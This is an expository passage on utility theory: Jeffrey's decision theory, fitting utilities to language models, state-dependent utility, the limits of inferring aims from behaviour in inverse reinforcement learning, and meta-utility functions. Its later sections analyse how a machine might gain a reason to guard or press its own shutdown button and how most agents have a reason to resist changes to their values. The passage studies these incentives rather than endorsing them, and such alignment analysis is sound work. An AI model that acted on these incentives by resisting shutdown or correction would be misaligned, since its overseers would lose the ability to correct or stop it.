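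Jeffrey's decision theory, which he worked out with Ethan Bolker and which Lewis used against desire-as-belief, suits such an agent. Because it attaches values to propositions, such as "we have a picnic", it doesn't need complete worlds underneath. If A and B can't both be true, the value of "A or B" is

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a picnic in the rain, worth 2, and a 30% chance of a dry one, worth 10. A picnic is then worth (0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 10)/0.4 = 8. We could divide the dry picnics further into those with and without wasps, and so on forever, but we don't have to finish dividing to say what a picnic is worth.

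This removes an implausible demand on mentalists, but it doesn't quite answer Thoma. In Jeffrey's theory, "I drink coffee" can have a value of its own, but Thoma notes that this still differs from liking coffee. The value is an average over the circumstances in which the agent might drink it, so it would fall if the agent came to expect more meetings, even if she liked the taste as much as ever. The theory also makes utilities harder to determine, because an agent's preferences usually fit more than one pair of probability and value functions.

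### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have recently tried fitting utility functions to agents whose insides they can inspect. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of outcomes. They asked the questions repeatedly and in both orders, and then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The model's chance of choosing x over y is supposed to be

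Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a standardised gap into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the triples examined. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, and in open-ended questions the largest picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from activity inside the models. By Dennett's test, this is fairly good evidence of a pattern.

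Critics doubt how much of the pattern comes from the models themselves. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Averaging over both orders makes this habit look like indifference, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that it is how models express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models' stated preferences changed a great deal with the format of the question. In the original paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far above lives in others, but when Khan and colleagues allowed "no preference" as an answer, the model mostly gave it.

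A later study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung, 2025), compared the topics models said they liked with where they went in a virtual environment. The two often agreed, though more closely for some models than for others. Rewording a wellbeing questionnaire without changing its meaning shifted the models' answers. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones used in all these experiments.

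Human answers also depend on wording and on irrelevant numbers, so instability alone doesn't show that a model has no preferences. But a function that fits one set of forced choices could easily be a product of the questionnaire. To count as the agent's own, it should also predict choices outside the data used to fit it, including choices with real consequences for the agent's task. It should stay roughly the same when the questions change in ways the agent doesn't care about. And it should combine properly with the agent's beliefs. For example, telling the agent that Vesuvio is open should change its choice but not its ranking of the restaurants.

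Thoma and Dennett could stop there, but a mentalist also needs evidence that something inside the agent corresponds to the function and helps produce the choices. Predicting utilities from a model's internal activity isn't enough, because a system can contain information that it never uses. Researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the model's choices change as the function predicts, both in conversation and in action. A person might pass such a test for her preference for tea over water but fail it for the utility of 0.7 she gives to coffee.

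## Can behaviour reveal which utility function an agent has?

Suppose an agent has a utility function that helps cause her choices. An observer might still be unable to infer it from her behaviour. This can happen even if she is perfectly rational, because her choices depend on her beliefs as well as her utilities. The problem is much worse if she makes mistakes.

### Two women bet on the weather

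A bookmaker offers two women bets on tomorrow's weather. The first thinks rain and sun are equally likely, but money is worth twice as much to her in rain, because she will spend it at the cinema and enjoys the cinema twice as much when it is raining. The second thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, and money is worth the same to her in both. If a bet pays £r in rain and £s in sun, its expected utility for the first woman is

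½ × 2r + ½ × s = r + s/2,

and for the second it is

⅔ × r + ⅓ × s = ⅔(r + s/2).

The second figure is always two thirds of the first, so the women rank all bets the same way. For example, both would rather have £4 if it rains than £6 if it is sunny. Nobody could tell from their bets that they disagree about the weather.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A bet reveals only the probability of each state multiplied by the utility of the prize in that state. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves, for one model of this kind, that any two combinations of probabilities and utilities with the same products fit a person's preferences equally well.

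In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, they determine a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. But he got this uniqueness by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. Using his method, we would conclude that the first woman thinks rain has a two-thirds chance, when she actually thinks it has an even chance.

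*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) describes an expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would mean nothing to her afterwards. She would therefore bet on his opponent, and anyone who copied her bets would probably lose.

Another of Baccelli's examples is Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He gives each outcome a 50% chance. If she lives, £x will have a utility of x for him, but if she dies he will become more cautious, and £x will have a utility of √x. He could bet on her death, or on an event that can happen only if she lives and that he thinks has a 10% chance.

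| Stake | Bet on the 10% event | Bet on her death |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 |
| £9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 |

An observer would infer from his large bets that he thinks the 10% event is more likely than her death, and from his small bets that he thinks it is less likely. This breaks one of Savage's rules, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong, which is not possible from the women's bets on the weather.

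Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. We could ask Mr Smith to compare having £100 and a living wife with having £100 after her death, although no bet offers him that choice. A mentalist can accept such preferences, but they are awkward for a behaviourist who wants to derive preferences from actual choices.

Choices would reveal more if the women could influence the weather, for example by paying someone to seed the clouds. The first woman would have a reason to pay, since her money is worth more when it rains, but the second would not. The first would also pay more if she had more money for the cinema, which would distinguish her from someone who wants rain for her garden. This test is often unavailable, though, because people often bet on things they can't influence.

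Several recent results are more encouraging, though they don't help with these two women. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) shows how to recover a person's utilities and the distribution of her beliefs from how often she picks each option in a pair. The method starts from prizes that are the same in every state and assumes that her utility for them doesn't vary with the state. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer 2024) starts from how a person ranks sources of information, such as a barometer and a weather forecast. If we know her initial beliefs, we can work out her utilities, except for any part that her actions can't affect, from a finite number of these rankings and a few facts about how much better one source is than another. If we don't know her initial beliefs, we can still find out what each source is worth to her, but for any initial beliefs we suppose she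 has, some utility function will fit the data.

Choices that could in principle separate beliefs from utilities may not do so in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that with realistic amounts of data, a change in the assumed beliefs can almost cancel a change in the assumed utilities. The paper doesn't claim that separating them is impossible.

### Every aim fits every behaviour

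So far the observer has known that the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what she can infer without knowing this. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to infer a person's aims from the person's behaviour. They use four notions:

- A policy π says which action the person takes in each situation.
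- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The person's utility for a course of events is the total of its rewards, perhaps with later ones counting for less.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the person's rationality and all of their biases.
- A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π, so that a person with that planner and that reward function would behave in that way.

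Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. She can't learn anything more by watching, and only has to find the right pair of planner and reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

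Suppose that a man goes running on dry days and stays in on wet ones. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that would fit him:

| Planner | Run, dry | Stay in, dry | Run, wet | Stay in, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: runs when dry and stays in when wet, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
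| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the first pair, the man wants nothing and behaves as he does anyway. With the second, he wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. With the third, he hates everything he does and makes a mistake every day.

None of these accounts is believable, but sensible accounts can conflict too. When he stays in on wet days, it might be out of laziness or because he really prefers to.

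Every account also has an opposite that fits the man's behaviour equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner for which (−p)(R) = p(−R) for every reward function R. If (p, R) fits his behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, if his behaviour fits his wanting health and being fairly good at getting it, it also fits his wanting illness and being correspondingly bad at getting it.

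Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the choice of scale, which doesn't matter. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain however many environments the observer sees, because a planner can make systematic mistakes in all of them.

### How badly a helper could do

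Someone who wanted to help the man might hope to find a policy that would serve him reasonably well whatever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that she can't. The regret of a policy is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best that any policy could achieve. The result is that for every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

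Whichever policy the helper chooses, there is some reward function for which that policy's regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

We can prove this by considering a reward function R and its negative, −R. Let G be the worst possible regret, and suppose that policy π′ has this regret under R. If the helper's policy falls short of the best policy for R by at least G/2, her regret under R is at least half the worst possible. If it falls short by less, it does better than π′ by more than G/2 under R. Switching to −R reverses the sign of this difference, so if the man's true reward function is −R, her policy does worse than π′ by more than G/2, and her regret is again more than half the worst possible.

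For example, suppose she has to decide for him on one wet day. Running may be worth 1 to him and staying in −1, or the reverse. If she sends him out, he may end up 2 worse off than under the better choice. If she tosses a coin, he ends up 1 worse off on average in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

This concerns only the worst case. The helper could expect to do much better if she had good reason to think the man is unlikely to want the opposite of what he seems to want. So she needs some way to decide which pairs are more probable.

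### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many hypotheses fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't exclude the degenerate ones.

Suppose the shortest program for the correct pair is a million bits long. If we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, we get a program for the man's policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, they only have to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. If the added instructions take 100 bits in total, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. It would need far fewer if a much shorter program could produce the policy without going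 through the correct pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that there is a shorter way. They point out that a reasonable account of a person has to include a lot of information about biases, such as why irrelevant digits seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a puzzle about gambles, the participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, despite long efforts, nobody has found a simple method for getting from behaviour to a reasonable pair.

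These arguments show that the correct pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than such complicated behaviour requires. A pair can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. A chess program contains information about how it chooses its moves as well as what they are, but it is much shorter than a list of its moves in every position.

If the correct pair were the simplest way to produce the man's behaviour, simplicity might exclude the degenerate pairs. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability, so even 20 extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a million times less probable than the correct one. It therefore matters a lot whether Armstrong and Mindermann are justified in treating a small difference in length as negligible.

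Their better argument uses the opposite pair, in which the program looks for the lowest total and the rewards have their signs reversed. A program that looks for the lowest total is no longer than one that looks for the highest, and reversing the signs adds very little length. So even if simplicity excluded all the degenerate pairs, it would give us little reason to think that the man wants health rather than illness.

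One might object that the same reasoning would undermine physics, since we could describe the universe either by ordinary laws and a starting point or by a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists don't worry much about the single law, partly because ordinary laws seem to give a much shorter description. Someone who only wanted to predict what the man will do wouldn't need to worry either, since every compatible pair gives the same predictions. She needs to know which part of the pair is his aim only if she wants to help him or to say that he has made a mistake.

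### What counts as a reasonable language

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. A language could use the single symbol 0 for the correct pair and take millions of symbols to describe any other pair. The correct pair would then be the simplest, so the argument has to exclude such languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages. They call a language c-reasonable if turning a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its opposite, never adds more than c to its length. They leave the choice of how small c should be to intuition. The lengths of the same program in any two languages can differ only up to some limit, but that limit depends on the languages and can be as large as we like.

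This is the least formal part of their argument, and it can look circular, because they define a reasonable language as one in which the result holds. They reply that the operations are very basic, such as finding the largest of several numbers, reversing a sign or ignoring an input. Any ordinary programming language can express these briefly. A language that needed long programs for these operations but only a short one for the correct account of humans would already have to contain a lot of information about what humans want.

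Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help much either. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the indifferent planner still does well, since it takes about as long as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three original pairs, but we can build others that divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

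### Assuming that people make sense

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as nearly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions.

The philosopher David Lewis considered a similar problem much earlier, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that we should take Karl to believe and desire what he ought to, given the life he has led. This allows for error, since a man with misleading evidence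 ought to have some false beliefs.

These principles exclude all three degenerate accounts of the runner. The indifferent planner gives him no reason to run. The anti-greedy one makes him act against his own desires every day. The greedy one gives him reasons only if he wants to run when it is dry and stay in when it is wet, for no further reason. Charity counts against attributing such a peculiar desire to him when a desire for health would explain as much. Lewis later gave the example of someone who could be interpreted either as wanting a long life, or as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis preferred the first interpretation.

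The drawback is that the interpreter has to decide what people ought to want. If she thinks nobody ought to love pain and a man seems to love it, she will look for another explanation, perhaps that he is doing penance or doesn't mind the sensation. She may often be right, but she can't then cite the rarity of people who love pain as independent evidence that pain is bad, because she assumed it was bad when she interpreted them. She also risks misreading people whose preferences really are peculiar, such as Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

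Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, proposes a method that relies on less controversial judgements. Let x be some physical structure, such as an animal. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that its utility function is u is

P(u | x) = P(x | u)P(u) / P(x).

P(x | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser would choose x to maximise u, and P(u) is higher for simpler functions. An animal increases the disorder of its surroundings, but so would almost anything else in its place. A chooser who wanted disorder would therefore have little reason to pick this animal in particular, so the formula gives little support to the idea that disorder is the animal's aim. Assuming approximate rationality also excludes the opposite pair. But if a structure keeps making the same mistake, the formula tends to count the mistake as part of what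 the structure wants.

### Assuming particular kinds of mistake

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to that person and β is how reliably they pick better actions. Suppose β is 1 and the man stays in on nine wet days out of ten. Then staying in must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than running. If he wants to run but stays in out of habit, that conclusion is wrong, and watching him on more wet days will only make the observer more confident in it.

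Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what might happen when someone mistakes habits or weaknesses for aims. Their model has users who watch videos partly because they enjoy them and partly because of tricks such as cliffhangers. When a system with complete information about the users tried to get them to finish videos, they finished about 77% of the time. Their average score was −2.4, worse than the 0 they would have scored by doing something else. When a system always picked the video a user would like best, users finished only about 46% of the time but scored about 3. Gorman and Armstrong assumed that the tricks have no value, so the simulation isn't evidence that cliffhangers harm anyone. But if that assumption is right, it shows how far people's choices can differ from what is good for them.

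An observer can do better if she knows which mistakes people tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer a person's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning. For this method, someone has to decide which biases to list. If the list includes giving too little weight to the future, the observer will sometimes describe as a bias what another person would call living for the moment.

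### Impatience

The way people discount the future shows how much depends on such decisions. Someone who discounts exponentially gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ, for some fixed γ, so she never changes her mind merely because time has passed. Psychologists have found that a hyperbolic weight of 1/(1 + kt) often describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what we can infer from the behaviour of such people.

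They give an example in which k is 1. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising there has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefits have a reward of 30 at the step after that. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. But once a person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. What she does depends on how she deals with this change:

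| Kind of agent | Joins | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to the plan that looked best at the start | yes | yes |
| Naive: always follows the plan that looks best now | yes | no |
| Sophisticated: allows for what she will later choose | no | no |

All three agents have the same reward function. An observer who assumed the naive agent was rational, and saw her pay for a gym membership and then go home, might conclude that she enjoys owning the membership.

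Even an observer who knows how a person discounts the future may not learn enough from his behaviour to advise him. Suppose a drinker gives tomorrow half the weight of today. If a drink is worth 4 to him tonight and the hangover −6 tomorrow, drinking is worth 4 − 3 = 1. If the drink is worth only 1 and causes no hangover, drinking is also worth 1, so he would behave the same way in both cases. But if he gave tomorrow nine tenths of the weight of today, drinking would be worth 4 − 5.4 = −1.4 in the first case and still 1 in the second. A friend who thought he should be more patient would need to know which case was his before advising him whether to drink.

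Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They consider noisy versions of all three kinds of agent, in environments that always come to an end. In nearly any such environment, for every reward function there is another that would lead the agent to behave in exactly the same way, but would make a different course of action best for an exponential discounter. The only exception is when the agent and the exponential discounter discount the next step by the same proportion.

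Some ambiguity remains even for agents who discount exponentially. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if an agent is noisily rational, and the observer knows both her discount rate and how her environment works, her behaviour determines her reward function only up to potential shaping. For example, suppose a walker doesn't discount. If we add 5 points to her reward whenever she enters a park and subtract 5 when she leaves, every walk that starts and ends outside the park has the same total as before, so she will take the same walks. We can't tell whether she loves arriving in parks and hates leaving them or has no feelings about either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to a much wider range of environments, and adds that we also can't learn the rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

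We could resolve some of these ambiguities by watching people in more situations. If the drinker would pay a lot for a hangover cure, his hangovers are probably bad. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that data from several suitably different environments can be enough to apply what we have learned to a new one, even if we haven't completely identified the reward function. But such methods assume that we know roughly how the person plans, which Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't learn from behaviour.

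Other researchers have sought only a partial answer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that two players' behaviour in a game may not determine a player's exact reward function, and looks instead for one that would lead to roughly the same strategic responses. It too assumes that some players are close to optimal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take, given uncertainty about how it thinks the world works. These approaches are reasonable for predicting an agent, but they don't show what it ultimately wants.

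### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how the agent makes its decisions. Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She might want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites.

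If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, so she seems to want money. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%, so she seems to want Bob.

Inferring an agent's preferences from its code relies on the labels meaning what they seem to mean. If a programmer had swapped the labels "chance of winning" and "chance of losing", we would draw the wrong conclusion. Human brains don't have labels, so we would need to find out which activity represents Alice's chance of winning, perhaps by seeing what makes it rise and fall. Then we would need to decide whether she calls because the chance is high or despite it. Looking inside gives us much better evidence than behaviour alone, but we still need assumptions to interpret it.

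### Hidden facts and missing facts

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not imply that there is no fact about what an agent wants. They assume that the person has a reward function, and show that his behaviour is also compatible with other reward functions. The women who bet on the weather disagree about how likely rain is, although they make the same bets. In the poker example, the two versions of Alice work differently, and that difference could make it true that only one of them wants to win.

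Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is slightly misleading, because whether the man wants to run on wet days may be an ordinary fact about his psychology that we can't infer from another ordinary fact, his behaviour. Their result would be closer to Hume's point if what the man wants depended partly on what he has reason to want, as Lewis's principle of charity suggests.

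Oesterheld says that a physical object's "true intentions" don't really exist and that we only imagine an actual utility function behind the probabilities in his formula. The probability he gives to a function then just measures how well it describes the object, and two people who prefer different measures needn't disagree about any fact. Lewis also thought of his principles as part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. If two interpretations of Karl satisfied them equally well, nothing further about Karl would make only one of them correct.

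There may be a fact about some of a person's preferences but not about others. On every plausible account, Hume's man hates pain, even if his laziness is a mistake on some accounts and a preference for comfort on others. We could then say that he hates pain without deciding which account is right. But if he has never thought about whether his comfort matters more than his fitness, and would give different answers on different days, there may be no fact about how he weighs them.

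This affects what a normative assumption is. One of Gorman and Armstrong's examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry. If anger is a real state, this is a generalisation about people that could be false, and we could check it by looking inside them. Another example is that moral values matter more than tastes when the two conflict. We could check whether a particular person's moral values usually outweigh their tastes. But if that person has never settled the question, someone who applies the rule is deciding for them.

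## What would a meta-utility function have to capture?

If a man has never decided how much his comfort matters compared with his fitness, no single utility function describes him very well. We could instead describe him with several utility functions and a rule for using them. In *Meta-utility function*, Yudkowsky uses the term for a framework that combines several simple utility functions into a more complicated structure. The structure might select one function to follow, mix them in some proportion, or replace one with another when circumstances change.

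### A button and an assassination

One of Yudkowsky's two main examples is an agent whose aim depends on a switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, considers a machine that should pursue some goal, such as making paperclips, until somebody presses a button, and should then safely shut itself down. We might give it one utility function for worlds where nobody presses the button and another for worlds where somebody does. Suppose it expects to score 10 on the first function if nobody presses the button, and 4 on the second if somebody does. If the chance of a press is p, its expected utility is

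10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p.

The machine's expected score rises as p falls, so it has a reason to guard the button. If it expected to score 20 after a press, it would have a reason to press the button itself. These incentives come from combining the two functions, since neither function assigns any value to the button.

The other main example is an agent that is unsure which aim is correct. In Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, cake is worth 8 to an agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. If pie is worth 9 in either case and the agent thinks the two histories are equally likely, cake is worth 9 on average, the same as pie. But if the agent learns which history is true before it eats, it can choose pie in the first case and cake in the second, which is worth 9.5 on average, so it has a reason to study history.

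One of these utility functions is "correct" only because the meta-utility function makes the value of cake depend on who shot whom. Someone who is unsure what to care about needs a less peculiar test. A realist might say that the correct function is the one that matches the truth about value. Alternatively, it might be the one that describes what the person would want if she were better informed and more reflective.

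Whatever the test is, the agent must be able to learn something about the result. Arbital describes an agent whose correct utility function is U₁ if a coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. Somebody tossed the coin inside a sealed box, then blew it all up. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave exactly as if it had one utility function, 0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂. Similarly, if a woman is unsure whether insect suffering matters, and thinks no observation or argument could make her more or less sure, she will make the same choices as if she cared about insects a fixed amount.

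### Adding up two aims

Suppose a woman has inherited a farm, which she can keep or sell to a wildlife trust. She is 60% confident in a utility function that favours keeping the farm in the family and 40% confident in one that favours wildlife. The obvious rule is to multiply the score each function gives an option by her confidence in that function, then add up the results for each option.

| | Keep the farm | Sell it |
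|---|---|---|
| First function (60%) | 1 | 0 |
| Second function (40%) | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total with the second function multiplied by 10 | 0.6 | 4 |

She should keep the farm on the first calculation and sell it on the second. But multiplying a utility function by 10 changes none of the preferences it represents. After the multiplication, she should keep the farm under the rule only if she is more than 91% confident in the first function. A larger multiple would require still more confidence.

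The same difficulty arises when we compare the utilities of two people, except that we can ask people how much they care. The woman could avoid the problem by acting on whichever view she is most confident in, a rule that EA Forum's *Moral uncertainty* lists as "my favorite theory" and that Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended. This rule needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake, and its result depends on how finely we divide the views. If the woman splits her 60% confidence in keeping the farm into 30% for keeping it for her children's sake and 30% for keeping it for the village's sake, the view that she should sell becomes her favourite.

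MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a common scale, mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They want theories in which a person is equally confident to equally influence what she does. The simplest proposal assigns 1 to each theory's best option and 0 to its worst. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested doing this separately for each decision.

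Lockhart's method amounts to a vote when there are only two options, since every theory that isn't indifferent puts them exactly one unit apart. Suppose someone is equally confident in three theories, which rank three job candidates as the members of Guala's hiring committee did. Her preferences should then be circular, as the committee's were. MacAskill and colleagues show that any method that rescales theories by their statistics separately for each decision can produce such circles. These methods also assume that each decision matters equally on every theory, although whether to tell a small lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian.

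They therefore prefer to rescale each theory once, across all the decisions a person might face. But fixing the best and worst options still gives strange results. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save the four members of her family by lying. Saving them moves her about four twenty-billionths of the way up the utilitarian scale, while lying takes her all the way down the scale of the theory that forbids it. By this method, she should not lie, even if she were only 0.000001% confident that lying is absolutely wrong.

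MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend giving every theory the same variance, which measures how widely scores are spread around their average. Suppose there are ten options. An absolutist theory gives five of them 1 and the other five 0, while a second theory gives one of them 1, one of them 0 and the other eight 0.5. Both theories have a range of 1, but the absolutist theory's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) is 0.5, while the second theory's is about 0.22. Dividing each theory's scores by its standard deviation increases the absolutist theory's range to 2 and the second theory's to about 4.5. The same adjustment would be far larger for Sophie, because nearly every choice she could face lies close to the middle of the utilitarian scale.

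This seems better, but the variance depends on which options we include and how likely we think they are. MacAskill and colleagues use the probability the person would have given to facing each option before she had any evidence. Two people who are equally confident in the same theories could then have to weigh them differently, because they started with different expectations about which options they would face.

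One could also object that a theory can't be treated unfairly, and that if very little is at stake on it, perhaps it should have very little influence. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say tells us how theories really compare, but they think it also helps stop unlikely theories from dominating decisions. Suppose a woman is only 0.0001% confident that it is wrong to lie for any benefit smaller than saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If we assume that her other theory values a life just as highly, the expected cost of a lie is about 10⁹⁴ lives, and she should refuse to lie even to save everyone on Earth. Most people would want to prevent this, but that is a further preference, which isn't part of either theory.

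### Wanting to want

A person may also have views about which of her preferences should guide her actions. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the example of an addict who takes a drug but wants his craving for it not to move him. Frankfurt called this want a second-order desire because it is about another desire. He contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who has no desires about which of his desires he acts on. As described in the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a wanton can still have conflicting desires. He might want both to take the drug and to avoid it, without preferring to be moved by one desire rather than the other.

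Jeffrey showed in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974) how to fit such cases into decision theory. His theory assigns values to propositions, including propositions about preferences, such as "I prefer abstaining to smoking." A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference.

It isn't obvious why he would. If he cared about a preference only for what it led him to do, he should be glad that he prefers smoking, because it leads him to smoke and that is what he prefers all things considered. One explanation is that his craving makes abstaining miserable. He might rank the possibilities like this:

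1. abstaining without a craving
2. smoking with a craving
3. abstaining with a craving

A smoker may give in to a craving even though he would happily take a pill to remove it. This may be because he cares about what kind of person he is, and would rather not be someone who needs cigarettes even if it made no difference to his comfort. Economists have recently tried to formalise this kind of concern. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, begins with a wife who is upset about the unwashed dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't just tell him to wash them, and she answers that he should want to. In Ji's theory, a choice has value partly for its outcome and partly because it reveals that whoever made it preferred that outcome to the alternatives.

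In the 1970s Sen proposed something more general: a person could rank whole rankings, for example by how moral it would be to act on them. There are six ways of ranking three meals without ties, and so 720 ways of ranking those six rankings, though Sen didn't require anyone to rank all six. Ranking the rankings lets a person express a second best. A man might think it most moral to prefer vegetables to fish and fish to beef, but also think that if he can't, he should at least put beef last.

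Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) gives the standard objection to a simple rule for a meta-utility function, that higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones. A second-order desire is only another desire, so being second-order gives it no authority over the first-order desires it conflicts with. For example, a woman who loves music but grew up in a sect that thinks it sinful might wish she didn't love it. Her wish may do her more harm than the music does. She might also have a third-order desire to be rid of the wish, and so on. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Watson replied that this was just an arbitrary ban on going to a higher order.

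Watson suggested distinguishing what people value from what they merely want. The addict wants to be free of his craving and also thinks he would be better off without it. This seems right about the addict, but the woman from the sect also thinks she would be better off without her love of music. To decide whether she is right, we would have to know why she thinks so and whether she would still think so on reflection. We learn very little from the number of levels between a preference and the thing it is about.

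### Changing aims by present aims

People often hope their aims will improve, but when they decide whether to change an aim, they can judge only by the aims they already have. Suppose a man cares only about collecting stamps, and someone offers him a pill that would make him love music instead. He expects he would collect fewer stamps, so he refuses, however much he would enjoy the music. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that most sets of values give an agent a reason to preserve them. This is true even if the agent doesn't care about its values for their own sake. Exceptions include a collector who also wants to develop new interests, and one who would get a thousand stamps for taking the pill.

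An agent that is unsure of its aims ought to be more willing to change them, but Armstrong shows how this can go wrong. In an example borrowed from a joke by the comedian Eddie Izzard, a machine thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which it should value. If it asks, it will believe the answer and act on it. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because at even odds three deaths have a higher expected value than one cake.

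| | By its present half-and-half aims | By whichever aim proves correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | ½(½ × 1) + ½(½ × 3) = 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 |
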